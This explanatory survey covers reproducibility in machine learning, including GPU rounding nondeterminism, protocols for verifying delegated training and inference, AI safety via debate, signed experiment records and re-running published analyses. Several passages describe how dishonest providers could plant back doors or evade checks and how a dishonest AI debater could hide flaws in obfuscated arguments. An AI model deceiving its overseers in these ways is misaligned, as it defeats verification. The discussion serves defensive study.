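Researchers often publish a score from a single run at temperature zero, since they expect a second run to give the same result. If a new method beats an old one by three points on AIME, but one team used two GPUs and the other used four, the difference may come from the hardware. Yuan and colleagues recommend either many runs with random sampling, with error bars, or a single run in FP32. (Results that come from repeated runs are best treated as samples, a point that belongs with other experiments that need new data.)

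FP32 removes most of the variation because its rounding errors are much smaller. On the 500-problem set, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers differ.

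### Why more precision isn't enough

Cooper and colleagues worked out why a few differences remain. They measured the gap between the two most probable tokens as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a gap of 0.1 means the first is about 10% more probable than the second. Over 2.6 million tokens, the typical gap was large, between 4 and 19 depending on the model. But about 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 were below 0.001. For small x, the share of gaps below x is roughly 0.1 times x.

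A token flips if switching to another GPU shifts the gap by more than its size, in the direction that reverses the order. In BF16 the typical shift between two types of GPU was 0.063. Half of all shifts go in the wrong direction, so the chance of a flip at any one token is roughly

½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003.

A 0.3% chance of a flip at each token is small, but the chance of at least one flip in a 1,000-token answer is 1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With LayerCast, the typical shift falls to about 0.00002, and the chance for the whole answer falls to about 0.1%. These figures are rough, but a more careful version of the calculation came reasonably close to the rates that Cooper and colleagues measured. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the answers differed between at least two of their three types of GPU, depending on the model and the test. With LayerCast, at most 0.51% of the answers differed.

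Under the formula, ten times more precision makes flips ten times rarer, but only a shift of exactly zero rules them out. For the shift to be zero, every GPU has to perform the same operations in the same order.

Standard software selects a different routine for each type of GPU, usually the fastest one for that GPU. Modern GPUs also have tensor cores, special units for multiplying matrices. The manufacturer, NVIDIA, doesn't document exactly how these round, and the details change between generations. Cooper and colleagues wrote a replacement, ReproFuse, that avoids the tensor cores and uses only ordinary FP32 instructions, whose results an international standard defines to the last bit. ReproFuse adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices.

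ReproFuse covers a model's linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of its computation. In all seven test multiplications, it gave bitwise identical results on the A100, L40S and H100, three generations of NVIDIA hardware, while LayerCast did so in none. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the only difference with ReproFuse was one token that changed where candidate tokens were exactly tied. The attention routine, which ReproFuse does not replace, caused the change, but the final answer stayed the same.

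ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in their 16-bit form. LayerCast is also slow, however, so exact repetition still takes extra time. Without the tensor cores, a typical matrix multiplication took 2.4 times as long while the model was generating text and 5.6 times as long while it was processing the prompt.

One of the differences that Cooper and colleagues found came from a changing prompt, not from rounding. One model's standard prompt included the current date, so its input changed when tests ran past midnight. This alone made answers diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts until the researchers held the date constant, and it looked just like a hardware effect. Using the compiler's `__DATE__` macro is the same mistake.

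### The same seed, a different image

People who generate images with AI often publish the prompt and the random seed so that others can make the same picture. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six image models by generating each image alone and then in a batch, usually of eight, with the same prompt and seed. When they repeated a run exactly, including the batch, every image was identical to the last bit. But an image generated in a batch almost always differed from the one generated alone.

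The exception was HiDream-O1, whose images stayed bit-for-bit identical under batching in BF16 and in one 8-bit format. In another 8-bit format, batching changed all of them. In a separate test, moving HiDream-O1 to a different type of GPU also changed every image. The images from another model, FLUX 3 Klein, changed in BF16, but too little to see.

The changes were largest in the two models that build an image token by token, as a language model builds a sentence. Structural similarity is a standard measure on which identical images score 1. Over 100 prompts in BF16, the average similarity between the image generated in a batch and the one generated alone was about 0.6 for Emu3.5 and 0.4 for Janus-Pro. The other four models, which start from random noise and refine the whole image at once, never averaged below 0.68 in this comparison. Conde and colleagues hypothesize that one flipped token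 changes everything after it, while small errors may average out when a model refines the whole image.

The image generated alone and the one generated in a batch were usually both acceptable. But Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard with the correct digits when it generated that image alone, and with wrong or garbled digits when it generated it in a batch. An auditor who tests a model only on single images could therefore miss a fault that customers see.

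Conde and colleagues also tested whether the other prompts in a batch affect the image. They put four of Janus-Pro's prompts into batches of eight, with different companions and in different positions, and each prompt produced the same image every time. In that test, the presence of other requests affected the image, but their content did not. This agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's account, in which the batch size determines the order of addition. Anyone with their own GPU can avoid the effect by generating one image at a time, which is slower.

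### Repeating a training run

So far, the model's weights have stayed the same. Each request starts from the same stored model, so a rounding error in one answer doesn't affect the next. In training, the software runs the model on some examples at each step and uses the results to adjust the weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so any difference carries over and can grow over many thousands of steps.

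Conde and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one bit of a network's starting weights produced a very different network after training. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, cite another study in which the same image-recognition network, trained repeatedly with identical settings, ended up with substantially different weights. Higher precision reduced the differences but did not remove them.

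Thread order also matters more during training. To calculate the adjustments, the software works backwards through the network, and a common routine for the attention step adds up its results in whatever order the threads finish. Two training runs can therefore differ even when every batch is the same.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own practice answers and the training rewards the good ones, so a single flipped token also changes the training data. One program usually generates the answers and another does the training, and the two round differently. If the training method assumes that the answers came from exactly the model it is adjusting, that assumption is slightly wrong. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on mathematics problems, the model's performance collapsed partway through a run that ignored this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the researchers either applied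 a standard statistical correction or made the two programs match to the last bit.

LMSYS describes two separate reinforcement-learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that produced identical curves. Besides deterministic text generation, this required an older version of the attention routine, a fixed method for combining numbers from different GPUs, and settings that prohibit any operation whose results are known to vary. So training can be repeated exactly, at least at this scale. Repeating the training of a leading model would be far harder, because it takes much longer and uses many more GPUs, and the hardware and software would have to stay the same throughout.

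People can easily copy a model's finished weights, just as they can keep a proof term without repeating the search that found it. A proof checker can decide whether the term is valid, but no similar program can decide from the weights alone whether a model came from the training its developer describes.

### Sampling, rounding and a changed model

A user can get two different answers to the same question for three reasons. The most common is random sampling, which the developer or the user has chosen. At temperatures above zero, the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it picks a token with a probability of 30% about 30% of the time. The second reason is the numerical variation described above, which is unintended. The third is that the provider has changed the model.

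*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps separate the first two. A model has to continue "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". It gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. At temperature zero, the software always picks the more probable word, so it picks "eggs". If doing the additions in another order swaps the two probabilities, it picks "butter".

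Suppose the software samples instead, by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and picking "eggs" if the number is below the probability of "eggs". With a fixed seed it draws the same number each time, say 0.4995. It picks "eggs" if the probability is 0.500, but "butter" if rounding has lowered it to 0.499. Fixing the seed therefore removes the randomness of the draw but not the variation caused by rounding. Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities vary most between runs when they are between 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The pattern was much the same in all four models they tested. They conclude that rounding probably affects sampled text as well as text at temperature zero.

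Setting a seed and using batch-invariant routines can't help if the provider installs a new version of the model under the old name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI lets users set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help them notice changes, but promises only mostly consistent results.

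Fu and colleagues mention work that compares a provider's outputs to find out whether it has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Ordinary variation makes such a switch harder to detect. If the service normally gives 80 different answers to one prompt, an 81st is not evidence of a switch, so an outsider has to collect many answers and compare how often each one appears. If the service were deterministic, one changed answer would show that something was different, though not whether it was the model, the software or the hardware.

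### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't try to get the same answer every time. In their view, Thinking Machines Lab has applied an ideal from ordinary software where it doesn't fit. Unlike a program that sorts a list, which has one correct output, a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and always giving the same answer to a prompt hides the others.

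Joshi and colleagues say that deterministic testing misleads people in several ways. A model may follow an instruction perfectly in one deterministic test but often fail when someone rephrases it. An ability that appears in some fraction of sampled answers may not show up at temperature zero. Some methods solve difficult problems by generating many solutions and taking a vote, which achieves nothing if the solutions are all the same. Most seriously, a dangerous answer may be rare enough that a single deterministic run never produces it. They also say that determinism helps attackers, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so every time.

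They accept that bitwise identical output is very useful for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some scientific audits. But as a general aim, they prefer a stable distribution of answers, where the frequency of each kind of answer stays about the same. They would also like the meaning of the answers to stay stable even if the wording changes.

Much of this is a good argument against testing a model only at temperature zero. It is a weaker argument against batch-invariant routines, which don't require temperature zero. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, uses it to compute a pseudorandom number to add to each token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The formula for these numbers ensures that each token is chosen with its assigned probability. Repeating a prompt with the same seed gives the same answer, and changing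 the seed gives a different sample.

With reproducible software, a tester can sample many different answers and still repeat any one of them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 samples. A test with 300 different seeds has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the tester can then re-run that seed, show the answer to a colleague, or check whether an update has fixed it. With ordinary software, the tester would still have the text but might not be able to make the model produce it again.

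Numerical variation is also a poor substitute for deliberate sampling, because it doesn't show how uncertain the model was. In the Feynman test, the split between "Queens" and "New York City" was 992 to 8. Rounding can only change the ranking of tokens that are nearly tied, so the model had probably given the two almost equal probabilities, and proper sampling would have produced each about equally often. The observed split reflects how busy the server was.

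The stronger objection is that repeatable answers take more computing time. If deterministic mode is 34% slower, the time needed for 1,000 repeatable answers would produce about 1,340 ordinary ones. Someone who only wants to estimate how often a model fails would do better with the larger sample, which makes the margin of error about 14% smaller. The slower mode is worth using when a particular answer matters, such as when an engineer is looking for the cause of a failure or someone needs to confirm that a given model produced a given output.

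## Settling a disputed computation by re-running one step

A company that rents GPUs to train a model usually can't repeat the training to check it, because it doesn't have enough GPUs of its own. A dishonest provider could stop the training early or hide a back door in the weights. The company could pay a second provider to do the same job and compare the results. If they differ, at least one provider is wrong, but the company still can't run the whole job to find out which.

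Refereed delegation is a protocol that lets a weak referee, who may be the customer, settle such a dispute by re-running a single step. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a version that works for any efficiently computable function, along with Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. Their journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that needs only one round of questions but covers a narrower class of computations.

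### Thirty questions about a billion steps

Suppose a program takes 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps. Its state after each step is everything that affects what it does next, such as the contents of memory. Two providers, Anna and Ben, start from the same state but report different final states. Their states must therefore match before some step and differ after it.

The referee looks for this step by repeated halving. First, Anna and Ben each send a hash of their state after step 536,870,912, the halfway point. The hash commits them to that state, because nobody can feasibly find another state with the same hash. If the hashes match, the referee asks about step 805,306,368, three quarters of the way through. If those hashes differ, the referee asks about step 671,088,640, halfway between the match and the mismatch. Each round halves the range, so about a million steps remain after 10 rounds, about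 a thousand after 20, and one after 30. By then the referee might know that the states matched after step 699,999,999 and differed after step 700,000,000.

The referee then runs step 700,000,000. The state may fill many gigabytes, but one step reads and changes only a few values, so the providers can send just those. To allow this, they compute the hash as a Merkle tree. They divide the state into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the hashes in pairs until only one remains. With 2²⁰ pieces, about a million, a provider can prove that a piece belongs to the state by sending it with 20 other hashes. The referee runs the step on these values, computes the new hash and checks whose claim it matches.

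If Anna is honest, Ben will be caught even if he makes up his answers as he goes along. Anna's hashes always come from correct states, so any state on which the two agree is correct. If Ben's answer matches Anna's, the search moves to later steps, and if it doesn't, the search moves to earlier ones. After 30 rounds, Ben has claimed a wrong result for one step from a correct starting state, which the referee can detect by re-running that step.

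A majority vote among ten providers fails if six of them collude. In refereed delegation, one honest provider is enough, since the referee can repeat the procedure for each rival answer. If no provider is honest, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde*, the referee still exposes all but one of the competing answers, but then accepts the last one even though it is wrong. If all the providers give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle, so the error goes undetected. The customer should therefore choose providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, for example by not relying on providers that all use one data centre. Two proof checkers that share code can likewise make the same mistake.

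The providers also have to agree on the program and the starting state, and anyone who stops answering loses. The procedure must be deterministic, meaning that every honest party who starts from the same state reaches the same next state.

### Two honest providers on different GPUs

Training and running neural networks often breaks that last condition. Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order in which a GPU adds the numbers. If Anna's GPU uses one order and Ben's another, their states can differ after a single sum even though both people are honest. The hashes of two nearly equal states look unrelated, so the referee can't tell from them that the difference is tiny. The search leads to this sum, the referee runs it on a third machine, and whoever used a different order from that machine loses.

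An innocent difference can also hide a dishonest one. Suppose Ben's GPU rounds differently at step 1,000, and Ben plants a back door at step 700,000,000. The states will almost certainly never match again after step 1,000, so the search ends there, and the referee, who may forgive the rounding, learns nothing about the back door.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical weights, but each type gave a different model, even with the same software and random seed, and with settings meant to make the software deterministic.

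### Fixing the order of operations

The most direct fix is to make every GPU do the same additions in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that does this. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many terms. RepOps adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order, but lets a GPU compute different entries at the same time and in any order.

Verde, their protocol, also adapts the search to neural networks. Hashing the weights after every training step would take too long, so each provider saves a limited number of checkpoints, say 20. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which the providers differ. The providers then re-run only the twentieth of the training that led to it, saving 20 more checkpoints. They repeat this until they reach a single training step. Altogether, they re-run 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the training, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints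 they would re-run about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion parameters the storage would grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

A referee with little computing power cannot re-run even a single training step of a large model, so Verde continues the search inside the step, among its individual operators, such as matrix multiplications. The referee needs to run at most one operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Sometimes the referee can resolve the dispute from the hashes alone, for instance when a provider has fed an operator something other than the previous operator's output.

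RepOps slows the providers down. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU, it increased the time to generate outputs by 58% and the time to train by 67%. On the smaller T4 GPU, the increases were 218% and 374%. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a larger A100, they were 98% for generating outputs and 126% for fine-tuning. The customer also has to pay two providers, so checked training of the 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 costs about 3.3 times as much as one ordinary run.

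RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, while leading models train on thousands of GPUs. When several GPUs split a sum, they also have to combine their partial results in a fixed order, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

### A log of rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order and remove the resulting differences afterwards. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits. The order of addition affects only the last digits of the 64-bit number, and rounding usually removes them.

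Rounding alone fails when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. As a decimal example, suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to whole numbers. The trainer calculates 2.4999 and rounds it to 2, but the auditor's GPU calculates 2.5001, which rounds to 3. To make the results match, the trainer logs "down", and the auditor rounds 2.5001 down to 2.

But the auditor shouldn't copy every rounding decision. If the trainer calculates 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, an auditor who calculates 2.9999 and copies "down" would get 2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values well away from the nearest whole number, and otherwise enters a code that means "ignore".

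With this log, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types. They trained an image network with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. After compression, the log for GPT-2 was about 20 MB per training step, so 100,000 steps would fill 2 terabytes. Almost all of the log is unnecessary. For the image network, the trainer made more than 400 million log entries per step and the auditor needed about 25 of them, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

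A dishonest trainer could also misuse the log. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the n values on which the auditor would follow either decision, then pick its preferred model from up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this risk is small because all of these models come from the correct data and settings, so the trainer couldn't insert a back door of its choice. The models also differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order.

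Arun and colleagues object that numerical differences may not stay within the extra digits. They also point out that a method relying on higher precision loses the speed of lower-precision numbers. The second point is fair, but so far their own library has the same limitation.

### Accepting differences within a bound

Another approach allows states to differ slightly. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that accepts a provider's result unless somebody challenges it within a fixed time. A challenger re-runs the model, and if the two results differ by more than rounding should explain, the protocol searches for the operator responsible by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. The models tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators, so the search took 11 to 13 rounds.

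The protocol has two ways to judge that last operator. One uses a mathematical bound on the rounding error, calculated from the operator's inputs. Such bounds must allow for many rounding errors in the same direction, although in practice most cancel. The other uses thresholds that Yao and colleagues measured on four types of GPU. For language models, these were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical bounds. But someone then has to run the operator and compare the results, a job the protocol gives to a small committee that votes. This works only if most of the committee is honest, which is a stronger assumption than having one honest party.

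Yao and colleagues tested the bounds by acting as dishonest providers, changing a model's intermediate values as much as the bounds allowed to try to alter its final answer. Under the mathematical bounds, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. Under the measured thresholds, none succeeded, even with thresholds three times looser, and the protocol never flagged an honest provider. These thresholds apply to four types of GPU, so providers with other hardware would need new measurements.

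In normal use, the protocol's software settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. But a challenger has to run the model once to discover a problem, and the dispute then takes between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one run of the model. Nobody would do this for every result, so the protocol relies on penalties. If cheating saves a provider $1 per job and checks catch 5% of the cheating, a penalty above $20 makes honest work more profitable. Such a penalty may not deter a provider that would gain far more than $20 from a single altered answer, although Yao and colleagues expect an effective attack of that kind to cost more than the job pays.

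### Statistical checks on generated text

An auditor can check a language model's output by feeding the provider's finished text into a trusted copy of the model and seeing whether that model could plausibly have written it. Generating the answer again and comparing isn't enough, because one different token can change everything after it. The check is fast because a model can process finished text all at once, while it has to write new text one token at a time.

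*TOPLOC* (2025) presents a method in which the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values. The fingerprint takes up less than a thousandth of the space of the values and, unlike an ordinary hash, tolerates small numerical differences. In its developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers used this method during training because strangers' computers around the world generated the practice answers. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The developers could save more time by checking only a random sample, since providers don't know which answers will be checked and lose their reward if an answer fails.

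A provider could still run the right model but choose tokens to suit itself, so the random choice of tokens needs its own check. *DiFR* (2025) describes one, Token-DiFR, in which the auditor uses the provider's random seed to work out which token the trusted model would have picked at each point. A few mismatches with the provider's output are normal because of rounding, but a different model should produce more.

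This takes a lot of text. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest provider's tokens mismatch 1% of the time and a cheaper model's 2% of the time. In 100 tokens, the auditor would expect one mismatch or two and couldn't tell the models apart. In 10,000 tokens, the auditor would expect about 100 or about 200, a gap much larger than the standard deviation of 10 to 14. Token-DiFR reliably detects wrongly configured models with 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but its verdict applies to the batch as a whole, so a provider that altered one short answer would probably pass.

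A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares intermediate values instead and can detect small changes in precision from a single token. It doesn't need the seed, but for the same reason it can't confirm that the provider sampled honestly. The developers recommend using both versions where the stakes are high.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A customer who receives a cryptographic proof does not need a second provider. The provider translates the computation into a large system of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof in seconds without repeating the computation. Such proofs can also keep the model's weights secret, whereas all the methods above require someone other than the provider to have the weights.

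Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million parameters. Their own method took 6 seconds for a similar step, but it requires a trusted auditor.

According to the version of TAO that Yao and colleagues presented in April 2026, proving a single inference took tens of seconds for small image networks and tens of minutes for large language models, and used up to a terabyte of memory. With those time and memory requirements, a customer might request a proof for one important answer but not for everyday use.

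Most of these systems also can't handle rounding as GPUs do it. They work with whole numbers, so developers first convert the model's weights and calculations. The proof then applies to the converted model, whose outputs may differ slightly from the original's.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026), a theoretical paper, addresses this problem for circuits, which are computations made of additions and multiplications. The provider claims a value y, and the exact value is C(x). The protocol uses two limits, Δ₀ and a larger Δ. The verifier always accepts an honest provider if y is within Δ₀ of C(x), and almost always rejects the claim if y is more than Δ away. Between the two limits, neither outcome is guaranteed.

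The verifier works through the circuit layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Because it also rounds, each check must tolerate a small error, and a dishonest provider could use this tolerance at every layer to make a large error gradually disappear. Das and colleagues set the tolerances starting from the input, so that an output error above Δ almost always remains too large to pass the final check.

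Their method lets the verifier do far less work than the provider. But the number of digits that their analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For a deep network, the required precision would be well beyond the 16 or 32 bits that GPUs normally use.

### Debate between AI systems

In refereed delegation, the referee knows how to carry out each step. In 2018, the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a similar arrangement for work that depends on human judgement. Two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a weaker judge. Their theoretical analysis assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

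*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces that assumption with two limits. An honest debater shouldn't need much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements should stay the same however long the computation is. For example, a model might make thousands of small judgements about wording while drafting a long contract, but a person would have to assess only a few sentences.

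If people always gave the same answer to the same question, debate would work much like refereed delegation. One debater would set out the steps, the other would point to one it considered wrong, and the judge would check that step. The judge might do this by asking a person whether a clause is fair to tenants.

Real people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgements as random. Suppose 70% of people would call the clause fair. If the judge asks one person and hears "no", that doesn't show that a debater who reported "yes" was lying. The debater therefore has to state the probability of a "yes", which here is 70%. If the opponent disputes it, the judge asks many people and compares the share who say "yes" with the stated probability. A random draw then decides whether the procedure continues with "yes" or "no". Neither debater may control this draw, because otherwise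 a dishonest debater could state every probability correctly and still pick the outcomes it wanted.

The random case also needs a condition on the computation itself. The judge can only estimate a probability, so small errors in the debaters' figures will go unnoticed, and a dishonest debater could make one at every step. To prevent these errors from adding up to a different result, the computation must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, meaning that if every probability is wrong by at most ε, the chance of the final answer changes by at most K times ε, for some known number K.

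Two ways of judging a contract with 1,000 clauses show what K means. The first picks a clause at random and accepts the contract if a person approves of that clause. An error of 0.1 percentage points in every probability changes the chance of acceptance by at most 0.1 points, so K is 1. The second accepts the contract only if people approve of all 1,000 clauses. If each clause has a 99.9% chance of approval, the contract has about a 37% chance of acceptance. If each has a 99.8% chance, that falls to about 14%. K can be as high as 1,000 here, and a debater could change the result with lies too small to notice.

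K also determines how many people the judge has to ask. Estimating a probability of 70% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 340 answers, and halving the error takes four times as many. Since the judge has to detect errors of around 1/K, the number of answers grows with K². A longer computation needs more answers only if it has a larger K. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised their main theorem for random judgements in Lean, so anyone can re-check the proof, but a proof checker can't establish whether people's answers behave like independent draws from a fixed probability.

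Debate also works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. In refereed delegation, Anna can do this because she has run the same program and can compare her states with Ben's. In an open-ended argument, there may be no second run to compare. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) mentions the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. The paper studies protocols in which a single AI system has to convince the verifier without an opponent, for computations that consult an outside source such as human judgement.

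### Records that a run took place

All of these methods test whether a result follows from a stated procedure. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, address a more basic problem. When a paper reports that a model scored 94.7% on a test, a reviewer can't tell whether any run produced that number. Some conferences ask volunteers to check that the authors' code works, but the published figures may not have come from that code.

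Keita and Homan call for records that tie each reported number to an actual run and that the author can't later alter or deny. They call this property experiment nonrepudiation and have built a tool for it, K-Veritas. The author adds `kveritas run` in front of the usual command. The tool then hashes the source files, captures everything the program prints, and measures its processor, memory and GPU use once a second.

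At the end, K-Veritas reduces the whole record to one 64-character hash and sends it to a separate service, which signs it with a key the author never has. The service doesn't see the data or the results. Anyone can check the signature, which becomes invalid if a single character of the record changes. One public record from October 2026 covers a training run of 2 hours and 23 minutes for a language model with 15 million parameters. The record includes the run's final score and the fact that it was the only run in that session.

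The number of runs matters because an author could run an experiment 20 times and publish the best result. K-Veritas registers every run made with it, including failed ones, but it can't detect runs made without it. It also relies on the operating system for its measurements, so an author who tampers with the operating system can feed it false readings, and the service will sign them. Keita and Homan accept this and argue that the tool still makes fraud harder than it is today, when an author can invent a result with a text editor.

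K-Veritas can also record the actions of AI agents. It logs each action of a chosen kind, such as a file change, before the action takes effect, so a faulty or dishonest agent can't skip the entry. The record covers the agent's identity, inputs and outputs, and the order of events. Keita and Homan don't expect anyone to confirm these entries by re-running the agent, since its outputs may differ each time.

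A genuine run can still give a misleading result. Suppose a researcher accidentally includes the test questions in a model's training data, and the model scores 99%. K-Veritas would sign the record, a referee would find no faulty step, and a colleague with the same code and data would also get 99%. But the model might do badly on new questions. Keita and Homan say that a poorly controlled experiment is still a poor experiment when its numbers are verified.

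A formal proof doesn't need this kind of record, because the kernel can check the proof term wherever it came from. A test score has no such checker, so a reader who can't repeat the run has to rely on evidence about the run.

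## Re-running the analyses behind published papers

Many readers could re-run the statistics in a medical or economics paper, though few can retrain a large model. The calculations often take a few minutes on a laptop and should require only the authors' data and code. Researchers have tried this on thousands of papers, with success rates ranging from about 3% to more than 95%, depending on which papers they chose, how much they repaired the code, and what they counted as a match.

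### What happened to 27,000 notebooks

A Jupyter notebook is a file that combines code with explanations and with the results from the last time its author ran it. Notebooks are convenient to test because the original output is stored next to the code. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, searched a public archive of biomedical articles for papers that mentioned both Jupyter and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 papers. A program then tried to re-run them without human help, and most dropped out along the way:

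- 22,578 notebooks were in Python, the only language the program could run.
- The program attempted 15,817 of these.
- It managed to install the required software packages for 10,388.
- 1,203 ran to the end without an error.
- 879 gave the same output as the original.

That is 3% of all the notebooks, or 8% of those that the program could start. Most of the crashes had simple causes. In 6,588 cases, Python couldn't find or load a package that the code needed. In another 1,249, it couldn't find a file, either because the authors hadn't shared it or because the code looked for it in a folder on their own computer.

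The 324 notebooks that finished with different output are harder to interpret. The comparison counted differences in cell numbering as well as in results, so some of these notebooks may have reproduced every result that matters. But only one of the 324 came with a standard list of the packages it needed, compared with at least 353 of the 879 that matched. Without a list, the program installed a standard set of packages, whose versions may have differed from the author's.

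Samuel and Mietchen had run the same study two years earlier. They found 9,625 notebooks and got identical output from 245. To repeat the study, they had to update their code because some functions were outdated and some packages had begun to conflict. The first run took five days and the second took 43, partly because there were far more notebooks and partly because of a power failure and storage problems.

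Biomedical researchers don't seem to be unusually careless. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites a study of public notebooks on GitHub in which 24% ran but only 4% gave the original results.

### Automatic repairs

Since many of these errors are simple, a program should be able to fix some of them. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, tested this on code written in R, a programming language for statistics. They took 2,109 collections of data and code from Harvard Dataverse, an archive used mainly by social scientists, and ran the R files under three versions of the language. A file passed if it finished without an error under any of the three. They didn't compare the output with the published papers.

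At first, 25% of the files passed. Then a program removed folder names that existed only on the author's computer, converted unusual text formats and added commands to install missing packages. After these repairs, 40% passed. (The paper's abstract gives failure rates of 74% and 56%, which would mean that 26% and 44% passed.)

These rates exclude the files that hit a time limit, about half of the total. Many of those files would probably have finished eventually, since some analyses take days. If they had all failed, the pass rates would have been 12% before the repairs and 20% after.

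To see whether code that runs also gives the right answer, Trisovic and colleagues chose three of the 127 collections in which every file had passed. In one, the results matched the authors' logs except for some decimal digits in one of three files. In another, the code printed its two correlations but couldn't save the graph. In the third, it printed the expected kinds of estimates but couldn't display its plots. This is encouraging, but three collections are too few to estimate a rate.

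### Journals that require data and code

Authors who have promised to share data may not do so when asked. In 2011, *Science* adopted a policy requiring authors to provide data and code on request. Victoria Stodden and colleagues tested the policy on 204 papers. They obtained material for 44% of the papers and could reproduce the findings of 26%, according to Antunes and Hill's summary.

SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, covered a much wider range of journals. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. They searched online for the data and wrote to the authors when they found none, but obtained data for only 24% of the papers. For a few dozen others, they could get the sources the authors had used to build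 their datasets.

Analysts then tried to reproduce particular claims. They called a claim precisely reproduced if every statistic they compared matched the published one, and approximately reproduced if the results were within 15% of the originals and any p-value was within 0.05 of the published value. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The approximate standard is fairly loose, because a p-value could go from 0.03 to 0.07, making the result no longer significant, and still pass.

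The Center for Open Science's programme summary, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, reports that 54% of the 143 papers tested were precisely reproducible and 74% were at least approximately reproducible. When authors had shared both data and code, the figures were 77% and 91%. When only the data were available, analysts wrote their own code from the paper's description, and 43% of papers matched precisely. When analysts also had to rebuild the dataset, only 11% did. These last two figures come from an accepted manuscript of the paper by Miske and colleagues, whose numbers differ slightly from those in the final version.

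The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to re-check published work, found a higher reproduction rate, 85%, in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). Its teams re-ran the analyses in 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, all from 12 journals that require authors to publish their data and code. Most of these journals also employ an editor to test the material before publication. The teams repaired folder names and installed missing packages themselves, and didn't count such problems as failures. Many other journals in these fields have no data and code policy or don't enforce it, so the institute describes its rate as a possible upper bound.

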